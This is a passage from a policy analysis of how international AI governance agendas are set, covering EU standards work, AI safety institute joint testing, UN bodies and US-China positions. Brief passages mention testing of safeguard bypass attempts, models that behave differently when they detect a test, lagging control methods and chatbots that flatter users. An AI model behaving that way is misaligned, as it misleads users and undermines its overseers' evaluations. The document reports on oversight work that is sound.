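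The European Commission cannot dictate a standard's technical content, but it can refuse to give the standard legal effect. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, in reply to an inquiry, that seven of its officials were following JTC 21's work as observers. It had also reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their scope, structure and level of detail. JTC 21 has good reason to take such comments seriously, because the Commission may reject its work.

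The first serious dispute was over quality management. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, quotes an unnamed expert who recalled a big push by American interests and large technology companies to use ISO/IEC 42001. But that standard treats risk as a threat to an organisation, while the AI Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the standard, a company selling recruitment software might weigh the cost of removing a bias against the cost of a lawsuit, whereas the Act requires it to consider the harm to applicants.

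The Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable. JTC 21 then went through it line by line, keeping some parts and departing from others. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the argument over the standard delayed work on quality management by more than a year.

### Where the delayed standards stand

The Commission's deadline for the standards was August 2025, according to the University of Birmingham, and JTC 21 missed it. That October, CEN and CENELEC asked the committee to form a small group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed it to skip the final vote if the earlier consultation and vote, known as the enquiry, went well, in which case comments from the enquiry would be addressed only in the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) set a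 target of the last quarter of 2026.

These measures reduced the opportunities to change a text. CEN and CENELEC called them exceptional and temporary, and pointed out that the working groups and the public would still see each draft. But seeing a draft is less useful if nobody will act on comments until after publication. If a trade union or consumer group misses the early drafting, companies may have already adapted to the standard by the time the group can get it changed.

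The first result was EN 18286, a standard on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. The Commission published the reference to the standard on 14 October 2026, which gave it legal effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The dataset standard went to enquiry in November 2025, but Portail Qualité still listed it as under development in July 2026, along with the standards on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias and conformity assessment.

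Delay gives a standards committee some influence over the law. Companies that have a legal duty but no standard for meeting it will ask for more time. The European Commission said in its reply to the Ombudsman that it was already considering guidance to fill the gap. It could also write its own common specifications, but was not planning to at that stage.

### Who sits on the committees

Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 people who worked on JTC 21. Of these, 55 per cent represented companies (54 people) or consultancies (24). Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for American firms, including four at Microsoft and four at IBM.

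CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so the researchers mostly searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee. They acknowledged that their list was incomplete and that they could not confirm everyone's membership. The Commission told them that the committee had more than 200 registered experts, and ITU later put the number above 300. The researchers saw no reason to expect a bias, but consultants looking for clients may be more likely than civil servants to advertise their committee work.

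In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission largely accepted the main finding. It agreed that industry supplied most of the participants and argued that technical standards need industry's knowledge. Later that year, it gave the Ombudsman what sounds like quite a different account, citing a questionnaire by JTC 21's own task group which found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee.

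Both findings could be true. If all 24 consultants in the campaigners' sample counted as independent experts, people not representing companies would make up 89 of the 143, or 62 per cent. The share depends heavily on whether consultants speak for their clients, whom they do not have to name publicly. The task group's results are on an internal platform, so outsiders cannot check how it classified people or how many replied.

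CEN and CENELEC defended themselves mainly by pointing to their openness, in a response the Commission attached to its reply. They cited the public enquiry, a website and a newsletter on inclusiveness run by the European Trade Union Confederation, and said they had done more to inform the public than was usual. Their rules stop participants from revealing who else took part.

National bodies cast the votes, and a multinational can join the national committee of every country where it has an office, so a count of members does not measure influence. Companies had 56 per cent of the seats on national AI committees in France, 50 per cent in Britain and 58 per cent in the Netherlands, according to *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025), which drew on the same investigation. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who supported the same view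 in a meeting and turned out to have the same manager. A former consumer representative said on the record that they had seen similar cases.

Trade unions, consumers, environmental groups and small businesses each have an officially recognised organisation on the committee, which receives EU funding but cannot vote. These organisations still have some influence over drafting. The one for small businesses leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk and quality management. But working groups often begin with a call for contributions, which helps any company that already has an internal policy to offer. Anthropic had the same advantage before the Seoul summit.

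There is little evidence on China. Corporate Europe Observatory found only four representatives of Chinese companies on JTC 21, all from Huawei. In January 2025, the chair of SC 42 was a vice-president in Huawei's research and development arm, and people from Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia led some of the working groups. Chinese organisations have a stronger position in SC 42 than in the network of AI safety institutes, to which China does not belong. But having a Huawei executive as chair does not show that Beijing controls the committee, because China's national body has a vote like any other P-member and the American National Standards Institute provides the secretariat.

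### How the safety institutes choose what to test

Governments came up with the idea for the network. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the signatories of the leaders' declaration also agreed to work together on the science of AI safety. The network first met in San Francisco that November, with the United States as chair. Kenya had joined by then, but Germany and Italy, which had signed in Seoul, were not among the first members.

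*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compares the early institutes in Britain, the United States and Japan. All three did research, helped to develop standards, and brought governments and companies together, but none had regulatory powers. With about a dozen staff and $10 million, the American institute had to be selective about what it worked on.

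Members of the network agree on joint exercises among themselves, without a ballot like ISO's, and the institutes willing to lead seem to have the most say over the subject. Singapore, which has four official languages, led an exercise on languages, and Britain, whose institute had specialists in cyberattacks, led one on cybersecurity.

American, British and Singaporean experts led the first joint test in November 2024. The institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model, for its academic knowledge, its ability to work in several languages and whether it invented facts that were not in a text it was given. They found that small differences in method could affect the results. This matters to governments that want to apply a common threshold, because one institute might place a model below it and another above it.

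In early 2025, the network tested two open models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Testers used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. The models' safeguards varied by language and type of harm. The reliability of another AI model's grading of the answers also varied, so human reviewers were still necessary.

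The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks using software tools. Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cybersecurity. The network was more interested in how to run such tests than in ranking the models. An agent's score can depend on how many attempts it gets, which tools it has and whether the simulated environment works properly, so a low score may reflect a faulty test.

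None of these joint exercises covered biological weapons or loss of control. National institutes test for these dangers, but detailed results could help an attacker or reveal a company's secrets, which makes them harder to share with ten governments. The joint tests were a reasonable place to start, but they improved testing methods more than they helped ministers learn which models were dangerous.

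### What the new names changed

When Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, it ruled out work on bias and free speech and started a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. It continued to test for dangerous capabilities, so the main changes were a narrower range of subjects and closer ties to the police and security services.

The change went further in the United States. The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in January 2023. NIST publishes a draft of such guidance, takes comments and decides on the final text without needing other countries' votes. In July 2024, the institute issued draft guidance on how developers should prevent the misuse of powerful models, and revised the draft the following January.

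In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre would still assess national security risks, but would also defend American companies against foreign regulation the administration considered unnecessary. In October 2026, its name changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the administration planned to move three of the centre's officials to the White House.

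The network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain's institute as coordinator. The new name describes the work already done in the joint exercises. It may also have been chosen to make membership easier to defend in Washington, though this is a guess. The risk is that a network that only improves measurements will give governments less guidance on what to do with the results.

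### Do these bodies set the agenda or carry it out?

ISO/IEC 42001 is the best example of a standards body setting the agenda. No law required the standard, and SC 42 published it while the EU was still finishing the AI Act, so Europeans had to decide whether to use an existing text. By June 2025 the European committee, JTC 21, had published 11 documents, most of them adopted from ISO and IEC, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 9* (2025). More than a third of the standards it was developing closely resembled international ones. SC 42 had supplied many of JTC 21's subjects and much of its vocabulary, but the Commission could still reject the ISO definition of risk because it had a law to compare the definition with.

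At the American institute, by contrast, the administration chose the subject of an evaluation. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for the institute to evaluate Chinese models. Two months later, the institute published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which found them less capable and less secure than leading American ones. The institute's specialists designed the tests, and the security findings may well be useful to buyers anywhere. A government can also take subjects off a technical body's agenda, as the same plan did when it told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework.

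SC 42 answers to dozens of national bodies and no single government can direct it, so whoever brings a draft and enough experts can get a project started. A government institute, by contrast, answers to a minister, so its staff have the most freedom on technical questions that ministers have not thought about, such as how to test an agent, and much less once a subject becomes politically important.

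### Frontier topics that still have no standard

The Commission's request to JTC 21 covers high-risk systems. It does not cover the AI Act's separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models, which the code of practice addresses. No harmonised European standard therefore covers companies' frontier safety frameworks.

The international list has similar gaps. None of the major titles that Portail Qualité listed for SC 42 in July 2026 is about thresholds for dangerous capabilities, loss of control, models that behave differently when they detect a test, or the conditions under which a developer should stop. The list is selective, so SC 42 could have a narrower project on one of these subjects. It was working on related ones, including risks from generative AI, human oversight, testing, and the information that a report of an AI incident should contain. The work on incident reports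 could help governments carry out the Paris Declaration's promise on incident reporting.

Some of the gaps are reasonable. A standard works best when specialists already agree on a method, and the joint tests showed that they were far from agreeing on how to evaluate agents. A premature standard could commit companies to a poor test for years. Other gaps are harder to fill because they involve questions that are not technical. A committee can specify how to measure whether a model helps someone make a weapon, but it has no special authority to decide how much help is too much.

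Committees tend to avoid that kind of question by standardising procedures. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, told Corporate Europe Observatory that this makes outcomes harder to enforce. A standard for frontier safety frameworks might require every developer to set a threshold, document it and test against it, but let the developer choose the level. Auditors could then certify compliance with a standard that has the same main weakness as the Seoul commitments.

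The ISO/IEC rules would allow a more ambitious attempt. A national body could propose a standard for measuring a particular dangerous capability, and the countries with safety institutes could probably supply the five sets of experts together. But they would have to lend SC 42 some of the few people who know how to run such tests, for a project that might take three years.

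## How does the United Nations choose its AI topics?

Any of the United Nations' 193 member states can propose a subject, and the General Assembly, where each state has one vote, can put it on the agenda by majority. The Assembly's resolutions are mostly recommendations. The Secretary-General can also suggest agenda items, commission studies, appoint advisers, convene informal meetings and give speeches, but he has no vote and cannot commit a government to anything.

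António Guterres used most of these powers on AI. Almost three years passed between the appointment of his advisers and a meeting of governments in Geneva. The UN published several of the drafts written in that time, so readers can see where topics were added and ambitions scaled back.

### From an advisory report to the Global Digital Compact

UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed the High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. Its 39 members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and its co-chairs were Carme Artigas, a Spanish official, and James Manyika of Google. Governments could lobby the members but had no vote on the recommendations.

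The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's best-known finding comes from its 2024 report. *Governing AI for Humanity* examined seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD's principles and the Bletchley Declaration, and found that the seven G7 countries had joined all of them while 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, had joined none. The comparison excludes UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024, which were open to all member states. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of non-UN initiatives, but it also helps the UN's case for a bigger role. Counting who joined can also overstate a country's influence, because the countries invited to Bletchley count as included even though Britain had fixed the objectives before formal talks with them began.

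The advisers recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a global fund and several smaller measures, but not a new international agency. Member states kept the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation that they adopted on 22 September 2024. They reduced the fund to a request for financing options. In July 2026, Guterres was still promising to submit his recommendations for a fund shortly.

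IISD's *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance* traces the panel and the dialogue to the advisory body. But the body's final report came out only three days before states adopted the Compact. If the advisers influenced the text, they did so through their interim report of December 2023 or by talking with negotiators.

The Compact was an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. Russia tried to amend the Pact on the day of its adoption, and the Assembly voted 143 to 7 not to consider the amendment. At a summit, the host would have had to change the text or do without Russia's signature.

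### How states edited the resolution

The Compact left the details of the panel and the dialogue to later negotiations, which the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain led in 2025. Outside organisations could send comments for three weeks in February, before a draft existed. After that, states edited the text. The UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue* lists five readings of the first draft and three of the next, compared with one information session for everyone else. The UN General Assembly adopted the result, resolution 79/325, without a vote on 26 August.

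Readers can compare the UN's 4 June draft (UN, 2025) with its 17 July draft (UN, 2025) and with the final text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

| | 4 June | 17 July | 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics for the dialogue | Six | Seven, with open-source software, open data and open models added | The same seven |
| Wording on capacity | "Capacity gaps", with no detail | Adds access to AI applications and skills in high-performance computing | The same |
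| What governments should agree on | A chapter on AI in the 2027 review of the Compact | A negotiated declaration | "Common understandings", reached through consultations |
| Panel members' conflicts of interest | Encouraged to disclose them | Required to disclose them | Required to disclose them |
| Limit on similar panel members | None | Two with the same affiliation | Two with the same nationality or affiliation |

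Countries without large AI companies would want the additions on computing and open models, although the drafts do not record who asked for them. The declaration was dropped in the last six weeks. This weakened the process, but governments still have to try to agree on something in 2027.

States also narrowed the scope. The 4 June draft mentioned the "non-military domain" only when describing the Compact. A draft that the UN (2025) issued on 24 June applied the limit to the resolution itself. By 17 July the limit covered all activities of the panel and the dialogue, and under the final text those activities "do not refer to artificial intelligence for military purposes". The UN General Assembly handles military AI elsewhere, for instance in its *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain*.

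Civilian and military uses of AI are hard to separate in practice. A model that finds weaknesses in software may be useful to both criminals and armed forces, but the dialogue can cover only its criminal use. Guterres acknowledged this limit in Geneva, according to the automatic transcript in the UN's *Setting the Scene*. He then called for a ban on autonomous weapons anyway, though his speech did not put the issue on the programme.

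### Who chose the themes for Geneva

The resolution left the main topics of each dialogue to two co-chairs. The President of the General Assembly appoints them, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. For 2026 the Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, chose Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* presents this as an attempt to shift influence away from the Western nations that usually dominate such forums. The shift was only partial, because Estonia belongs to both the EU and NATO.

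López and Tammsaar could have added an eighth topic, because the resolution introduces its seven with the word "including". They kept to the seven and grouped them into four clusters, and the UN's page for the event shows which paragraph of the resolution each part came from. Leaving a topic out would have annoyed the states that had pushed for it. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) says that keeping all member states on board took careful political deliberation, including over the design of the clusters.

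While the co-chairs were planning, the UN ran six months of consultations and received more than 1,500 written submissions. In more than 500 of them, respondents asked for the process to continue after July. IT-Online reported that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. In an interview in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), Tammsaar explained the governments' priority by saying that developing countries worried they might fall behind and never catch up.

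The ranking should not carry too much weight. The submission from CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, shows that the form asked people to select up to four of the seven topics. If the UN ranked the topics by how often people selected them, the top topic may not be the one most respondents cared about most. For example, suppose six of ten governments care most about safety but also select capacity, and the other four select capacity but not safety. Capacity then comes first, by ten selections to six, even though most of the governments care most about safety. IT-Online gives the order without the numbers, so it is impossible to tell how close the result was. The respondents were also self-selected, and an individual's submission is not comparable with a government's.

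Timing was also a problem. An Indian research centre and the Global Network Initiative (CCG and GNI, 2026) noted that the co-chairs' draft themes appeared after the UN had published the form. People who answered early were commenting on the resolution's list without having seen the proposed programme.

### What happened to safety

Delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The other 30 UN member states did not send one, although speakers often said that all 193 were taking part. The timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* shows that the sessions on opportunities and on AI divides ran at the same time on the first afternoon, so a country with one expert had to choose between them. Safety and human rights were covered the next morning.

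The co-chairs published their summary in September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four areas in which they saw "emerging convergence", and these can be compared with the programme.

| Topics in the resolution | Cluster in Geneva | Convergence that the co-chairs reported |
|---|---|---|
| Social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications | AI opportunities and implications | AI has great promise and wide implications |
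| Capacity gaps; open software, data and models | Bridging AI divides | Divides persist, and closing them needs investment and cooperation |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI; compatible approaches to governance | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | No government, company or institution can govern AI alone; approaches should be compatible |
| Human rights; transparency, accountability and human oversight | Human rights and oversight | Human rights matter throughout AI's life cycle, above all the protection of children |

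One of the four points of convergence is devoted to capacity, the governments' first choice, but none is devoted to safety, the first choice of most other groups. The only part of the safety cluster that was kept is making different countries' rules compatible. This was not a nondecision, because safety was on the programme and delegates discussed it. A list of convergences can include only what governments broadly agree on, and the co-chairs wrote that views still differed on the scope, priorities and institutions of AI governance. They may have thought any stronger sentence on safety would start an argument. A minister who reads only the four points will not learn that most of the other groups the UN consulted put safety first.

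Child protection is in the summary's short list, although none of the resolution's seven topics mentions children. In his opening speech, Guterres had proposed a pledge under which companies would test any system that children can use, prevent it from producing sexual images of children, and connect a child in distress with a human being. He had all the access he needed to promote the subject, but it would probably have reached the summary without him, because G7 leaders had adopted a declaration on protecting minors online three weeks earlier and almost no government objects to protecting children.

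The Global South Alliance, a civil society coalition, made a harder request, for agreed definitions of "AI red lines", but did not get them. Its submission, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), called these definitions a critical outcome for the meeting. Guterres used the phrase "red lines" in Geneva, mainly for the principle that humans must make the final decision in fields such as justice, health care and policing, but the four areas of convergence contain no prohibitions.

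### Forty scientists and their report

The Secretary-General had more control over the choice of scientists than over the choice of topics. His open call for members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI drew more than 2,600 candidates, and he recommended 40 of them to the Assembly. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026, over American objections. Because there were 40 names for 40 places, states faced something close to the yes-or-no choice in Romer and Rosenthal's model. The June 2025 draft had called the slate a "closed list", but negotiators later removed the word "closed".

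States limited the Secretary-General's choice of panel members. He had to balance regions and sexes, give due consideration to governments' nominees, and exclude UN employees. No more than two members can share a nationality, so the United States and China can have at most four of the 40 seats between them. According to the panel's report, the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has roughly 15 per cent. The nationality limit makes it difficult to dismiss the panel as a tool of the leading AI powers, but it also excludes many of the people who know the most advanced systems best.

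The panel's members serve for three years in a personal capacity and elect their own co-chairs, currently Maria Ressa and Yoshua Bengio. Bengio also leads the *International AI Safety Report*. The resolution gives governments no right to approve the panel's text. It requires the report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the co-chairs must hear states' views in the Assembly up to twice a year.

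The preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026, five days before the Geneva meeting. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), describes its main findings. The panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. It documented links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe mental health problems. It also argued that countries are divided by their ability to influence how AI develops, as well as by their access to it. In the press release, which Xinhua quoted, Bengio said that science could not currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm.

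That rate of doubling is awkward for a body that meets once a year. If it continued for the ten months between the first and second dialogues, agents could handle tasks about three to six times as long by the second. The advisory body had recommended meeting twice a year, according to HealthAI, a non-profit that works on AI in medicine.

The co-chairs made no policy recommendations, saying that these would politicise the panel's evidence. They can still influence the agenda by choosing which subjects to study. Between annual reports, the panel is producing briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of different kinds of AI governance. A brief on what works in governance could come close to recommending a policy.

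### The second dialogue

The next meeting will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, seven weeks before the AI summit in Geneva. The panel will present its next annual report at the New York meeting. On 16 October 2026, Baerbock's successor as President of the General Assembly appointed the co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea.

Williams and Cha have a harder job than López and Tammsaar did. Besides choosing topics and writing a summary, they must hold the consultations on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance, which will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. In a piece for the Center on International Cooperation, Joris de Mooij suggests using the panel's work to guide both the consultations and the structure of the meeting. This would give scientists some influence over the list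 of topics for the first time in the process. But the resolution only requires the panel to present its report, and doesn't require the co-chairs to build a programme around it.

The panel has a three-year term, but the Assembly has so far provided for only one more dialogue, as participants in the Brookings discussion pointed out. At the 2027 review, governments can extend both bodies, change them or let them lapse. Co-chairs who want the dialogue to continue therefore have a reason to avoid topics that might turn a large group of states against it.

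### How the Security Council takes up AI

The Security Council is a much quicker route. It deals with international peace and security, so the exclusion of military AI does not apply, and it has only 15 members. The presidency rotates monthly among them in English alphabetical order. The president draws up the month's programme with the other members and can propose a meeting on a theme of its choice, suggest speakers and circulate a paper with questions for them.

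Other Security Council members can object to the agenda or to a speaker. These are procedural matters, so the Council needs only nine votes to decide them, and the five permanent members have no veto. A Council president with enough support can therefore get AI discussed for a day even if the United States or China would prefer otherwise.

Britain held the Security Council presidency in July 2023 and scheduled the Council's first formal meeting on AI for 18 July, six weeks after Rishi Sunak had announced the Bletchley summit. The foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired it. The speakers were Guterres, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and the Chinese researcher Zeng Yi. The meeting publicized Britain's interest in AI, but the Council adopted no text.

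On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council, the Associated Press reported. The briefing came seven weeks before the Paris Declaration, while France held the Council's presidency. France controlled the calendar, but the briefing may not have been its idea, since any member can ask for a meeting. South Korea had chaired a Council debate on AI a year earlier. Both countries have also hosted AI summits, so the same few governments have used different forums to keep AI in front of leaders.

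Altman and Amodei spoke directly to the governments with the most military power, access that the 1,500 submissions to the dialogue could not provide. Turning such a briefing into an obligation is harder. The Council can adopt binding resolutions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them, and two of those members, the United States and China, are home to most of the leading developers. The presidency helps a government raise an issue and get it onto the agenda, but it hardly helps get a rule adopted.

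### Wide membership and weak results

The case for the UN's slow process is that it includes countries that have no other way to take part. The experts at the Brookings discussion, whom Tanner and colleagues do not name, were divided about Geneva. More than one saw it as the first real chance for governments in the Global South to influence AI governance, while others found the Geneva discussion abstract and could not see what it would lead to. Both views can be right, because the list of topics changed in developing countries' favour, possibly through their own influence, but nobody at the meeting had to promise anything.

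The dialogue avoids the deadlock in the five-state example because governments are not asked to adopt a rule. Money is also a constraint. The resolution asks the Secretary-General to support the panel and the dialogue within existing resources, and it leaves delegates from poorer countries dependent on donors to pay for their travel.

Like the summit declarations, the dialogue requires little of governments. Tammsaar seemed to have this weakness in mind when he closed the Geneva meeting. According to the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, he passed on a challenge to return in 2027 with named and supported commitments instead of restated principles.

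The value of a wide membership depends on the topic. It helps a great deal with capacity-building, because the countries that need computing power and training can negotiate directly with those that could pay for them. It would help with incident reporting, since a model can cause harm anywhere and 193 countries will notice more incidents than 28. It helps much less with limiting the training of the most capable models, because only a handful of governments could enforce a limit and the others can only press them to do so.

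If Finland, Norway or any other state that signed the September call wants more than a dialogue, it could submit a draft resolution to the General Assembly to create a new institution. A majority could set it up, as the Assembly did with the scientific panel, but paying for it from the UN's regular budget would take two-thirds of the votes. The new body could convene states and publish standards, but it could inspect an AI company only if the government of that company's country agreed.

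## What can the United States and China add or block?

Most of the companies that an agreement on frontier AI would have to cover are American or Chinese, so an agreement without those two countries would leave most of them out. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI are based in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu are based in China. Some important developers are based elsewhere, such as Mistral AI in France.

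The two governments can therefore add authority over those companies, which no other country can supply. They can also remove most of an agreement's value by not joining it. They can't easily stop other governments from discussing a subject, because a summit host needs nobody's permission and the UN General Assembly decides by majority.

### The refusals at Paris

A draft of France's statement for the February 2025 summit leaked shortly before the leaders met, and safety campaigners complained that it contained too little about severe risks. The signatories of the final text, including China, called for wider access to AI, less market concentration, benefits for workers, environmental sustainability and closer cooperation on governance.

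J.D. Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, criticised the EU's digital laws and advised other governments against relying on technology from authoritarian states. The United States then declined to sign the summit's statement. It did not publish a list of objections, so the speech is the best guide to its reasons. Because the statement was voluntary and regulated nobody, Vance's argument better explains a dislike of its general direction than an objection to any particular clause.

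Britain gave almost the opposite reason for refusing. The prime minister's office said it agreed with much of the statement but found too little practical clarity on global governance and too little about national security. It denied following the United States. This explanation is open to some doubt because Keir Starmer's government wanted good relations with Donald Trump, but it fits Britain's decision later that week to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. A stronger passage on security might have pleased both governments, but more detail on global governance would have given the United States another reason to refuse.

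The refusals did not stop France from issuing the statement, and they did little harm to frontier safety because the text contained no new commitment on frontier models. A refusal matters more when the text includes requests to developers, or when other governments soften a draft to avoid a refusal. Governments may have softened a text this way in 2025 at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). Trump left South Korea before the leaders' summit, but according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*, analysts still saw Washington's views in the final declaration. Unlike the previous year's, it mentioned neither multilateralism nor the World Trade Organization. American officials may have asked for the omission, or the other governments may have guessed what Trump would reject.

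### The American case against new institutions

American policy changed with the president. In March 2024, under Joe Biden, the United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which called for safe, secure and trustworthy systems. More than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored it. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 complained that international bodies had promoted burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had influenced some of them. That September, the White House technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI.

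His speech did not stop the General Assembly from appointing its scientific panel in February 2026. The vote was 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition.

The United States has more control over the G20 this year because it holds the presidency. Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* on 1 September that Washington would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Kratsios and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, hosted the first meeting, in North Carolina. Unusually for a meeting of governments, Sam Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended in person, and Elon Musk joined by video. Canada signalled that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public trust and safety.

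Stan called the American argument "procedural rather than substantive", because Washington was not proposing rules of its own. The American position resembles the nondecision-making that Bachrach and Baratz described. If no forum has the authority to write rules, governments never have to decide what the rules should be. Nondecision-making is usually hard to prove, but here an official announced the position in advance.

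The G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December, so it is too early to say whether the attempt will succeed. The G20 cannot compel anyone, so its text could not prevent other countries from creating an institution elsewhere. But the text could embarrass governments that accepted the American wording and later wanted to join one.

The administration makes international agreements on AI when it can choose the partners and the subject. One example is its November declaration on supply chains, which India, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed along with older allies, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*.

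### The forums that China proposed

China has signed some texts proposed by other countries, including those from the Bletchley and Paris summits, and has proposed its own. Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit and a day after the United States tightened its controls on advanced chips. The initiative supported testing AI systems according to their level of risk and discussing an international institution within the UN. It also opposed exclusive groups and criticised American export controls by objecting to technological barriers that hold back other countries' AI.

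In July 2024, the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, which the United States co-sponsored. A year later, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Dawn reported that Xi promoted it at the 2025 APEC summit, saying it could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community".

The proposal took a year to attract formal members. No country had announced that it was joining until 29 signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reported that the signatories included China, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela and many African and Asian countries. António Guterres attended the ceremony. The Business Times' *The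 real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* noted that no G7 or EU country had joined.

By late November, 38 countries had signed the agreement. China's foreign ministry said China was the first to ratify it, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* (2026). The Russian government's decree accepting the agreement took effect on 26 November, according to Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026). Клерк.ру also reports that the agreement itself took effect that day, but this may apply only to Russia.

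The World AI Cooperation Organization's stated aims are to promote cooperation and ensure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Its planned work is mostly about access to AI. Клерк.ру mentions sharing technology, coordinating national strategies, running joint research and education projects, and using AI in industry and medicine.

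Members can raise their own subjects. At the organisation's first summit, in Beijing, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics and called for affordable access to computing power and models, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Iran also raised the military use of AI, which the UN's Global Dialogue cannot discuss. An Iranian official said some members had received the ethics proposal well, but he was describing his own country's proposal.

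WAICO gives China a forum in which it is the host, the keeper of the treaty and by far the strongest AI power. Most other members want access to AI technology, which China can offer. The organisation is less promising for frontier safety, because hardly any leading developers outside China have their headquarters in a member country, and Beijing does not need an international body to regulate Chinese companies. The Business Times argues that WAICO can influence how the world uses AI without any authority. This is plausible for what WAICO's members buy and how they train their officials, but much less so for how American companies build their models.

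### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

Biden and Xi reached a narrower understanding in Lima that November, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts. The promise changed little for the United States, whose 2022 nuclear policy already required a human in the loop, but it put a Chinese commitment on record.

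Trump and Xi met in Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Fudan University (2026) credited the meeting with bringing AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue". Contributors to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists on science and technology relations, were unsure how much the newly announced consultation channels would achieve. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit, the two countries would support each other as hosts of that year's G20 and APEC summits. That commitment mentions neither AI nor safety, but it makes each leader less likely to face open opposition from the other at the summit he hosts.

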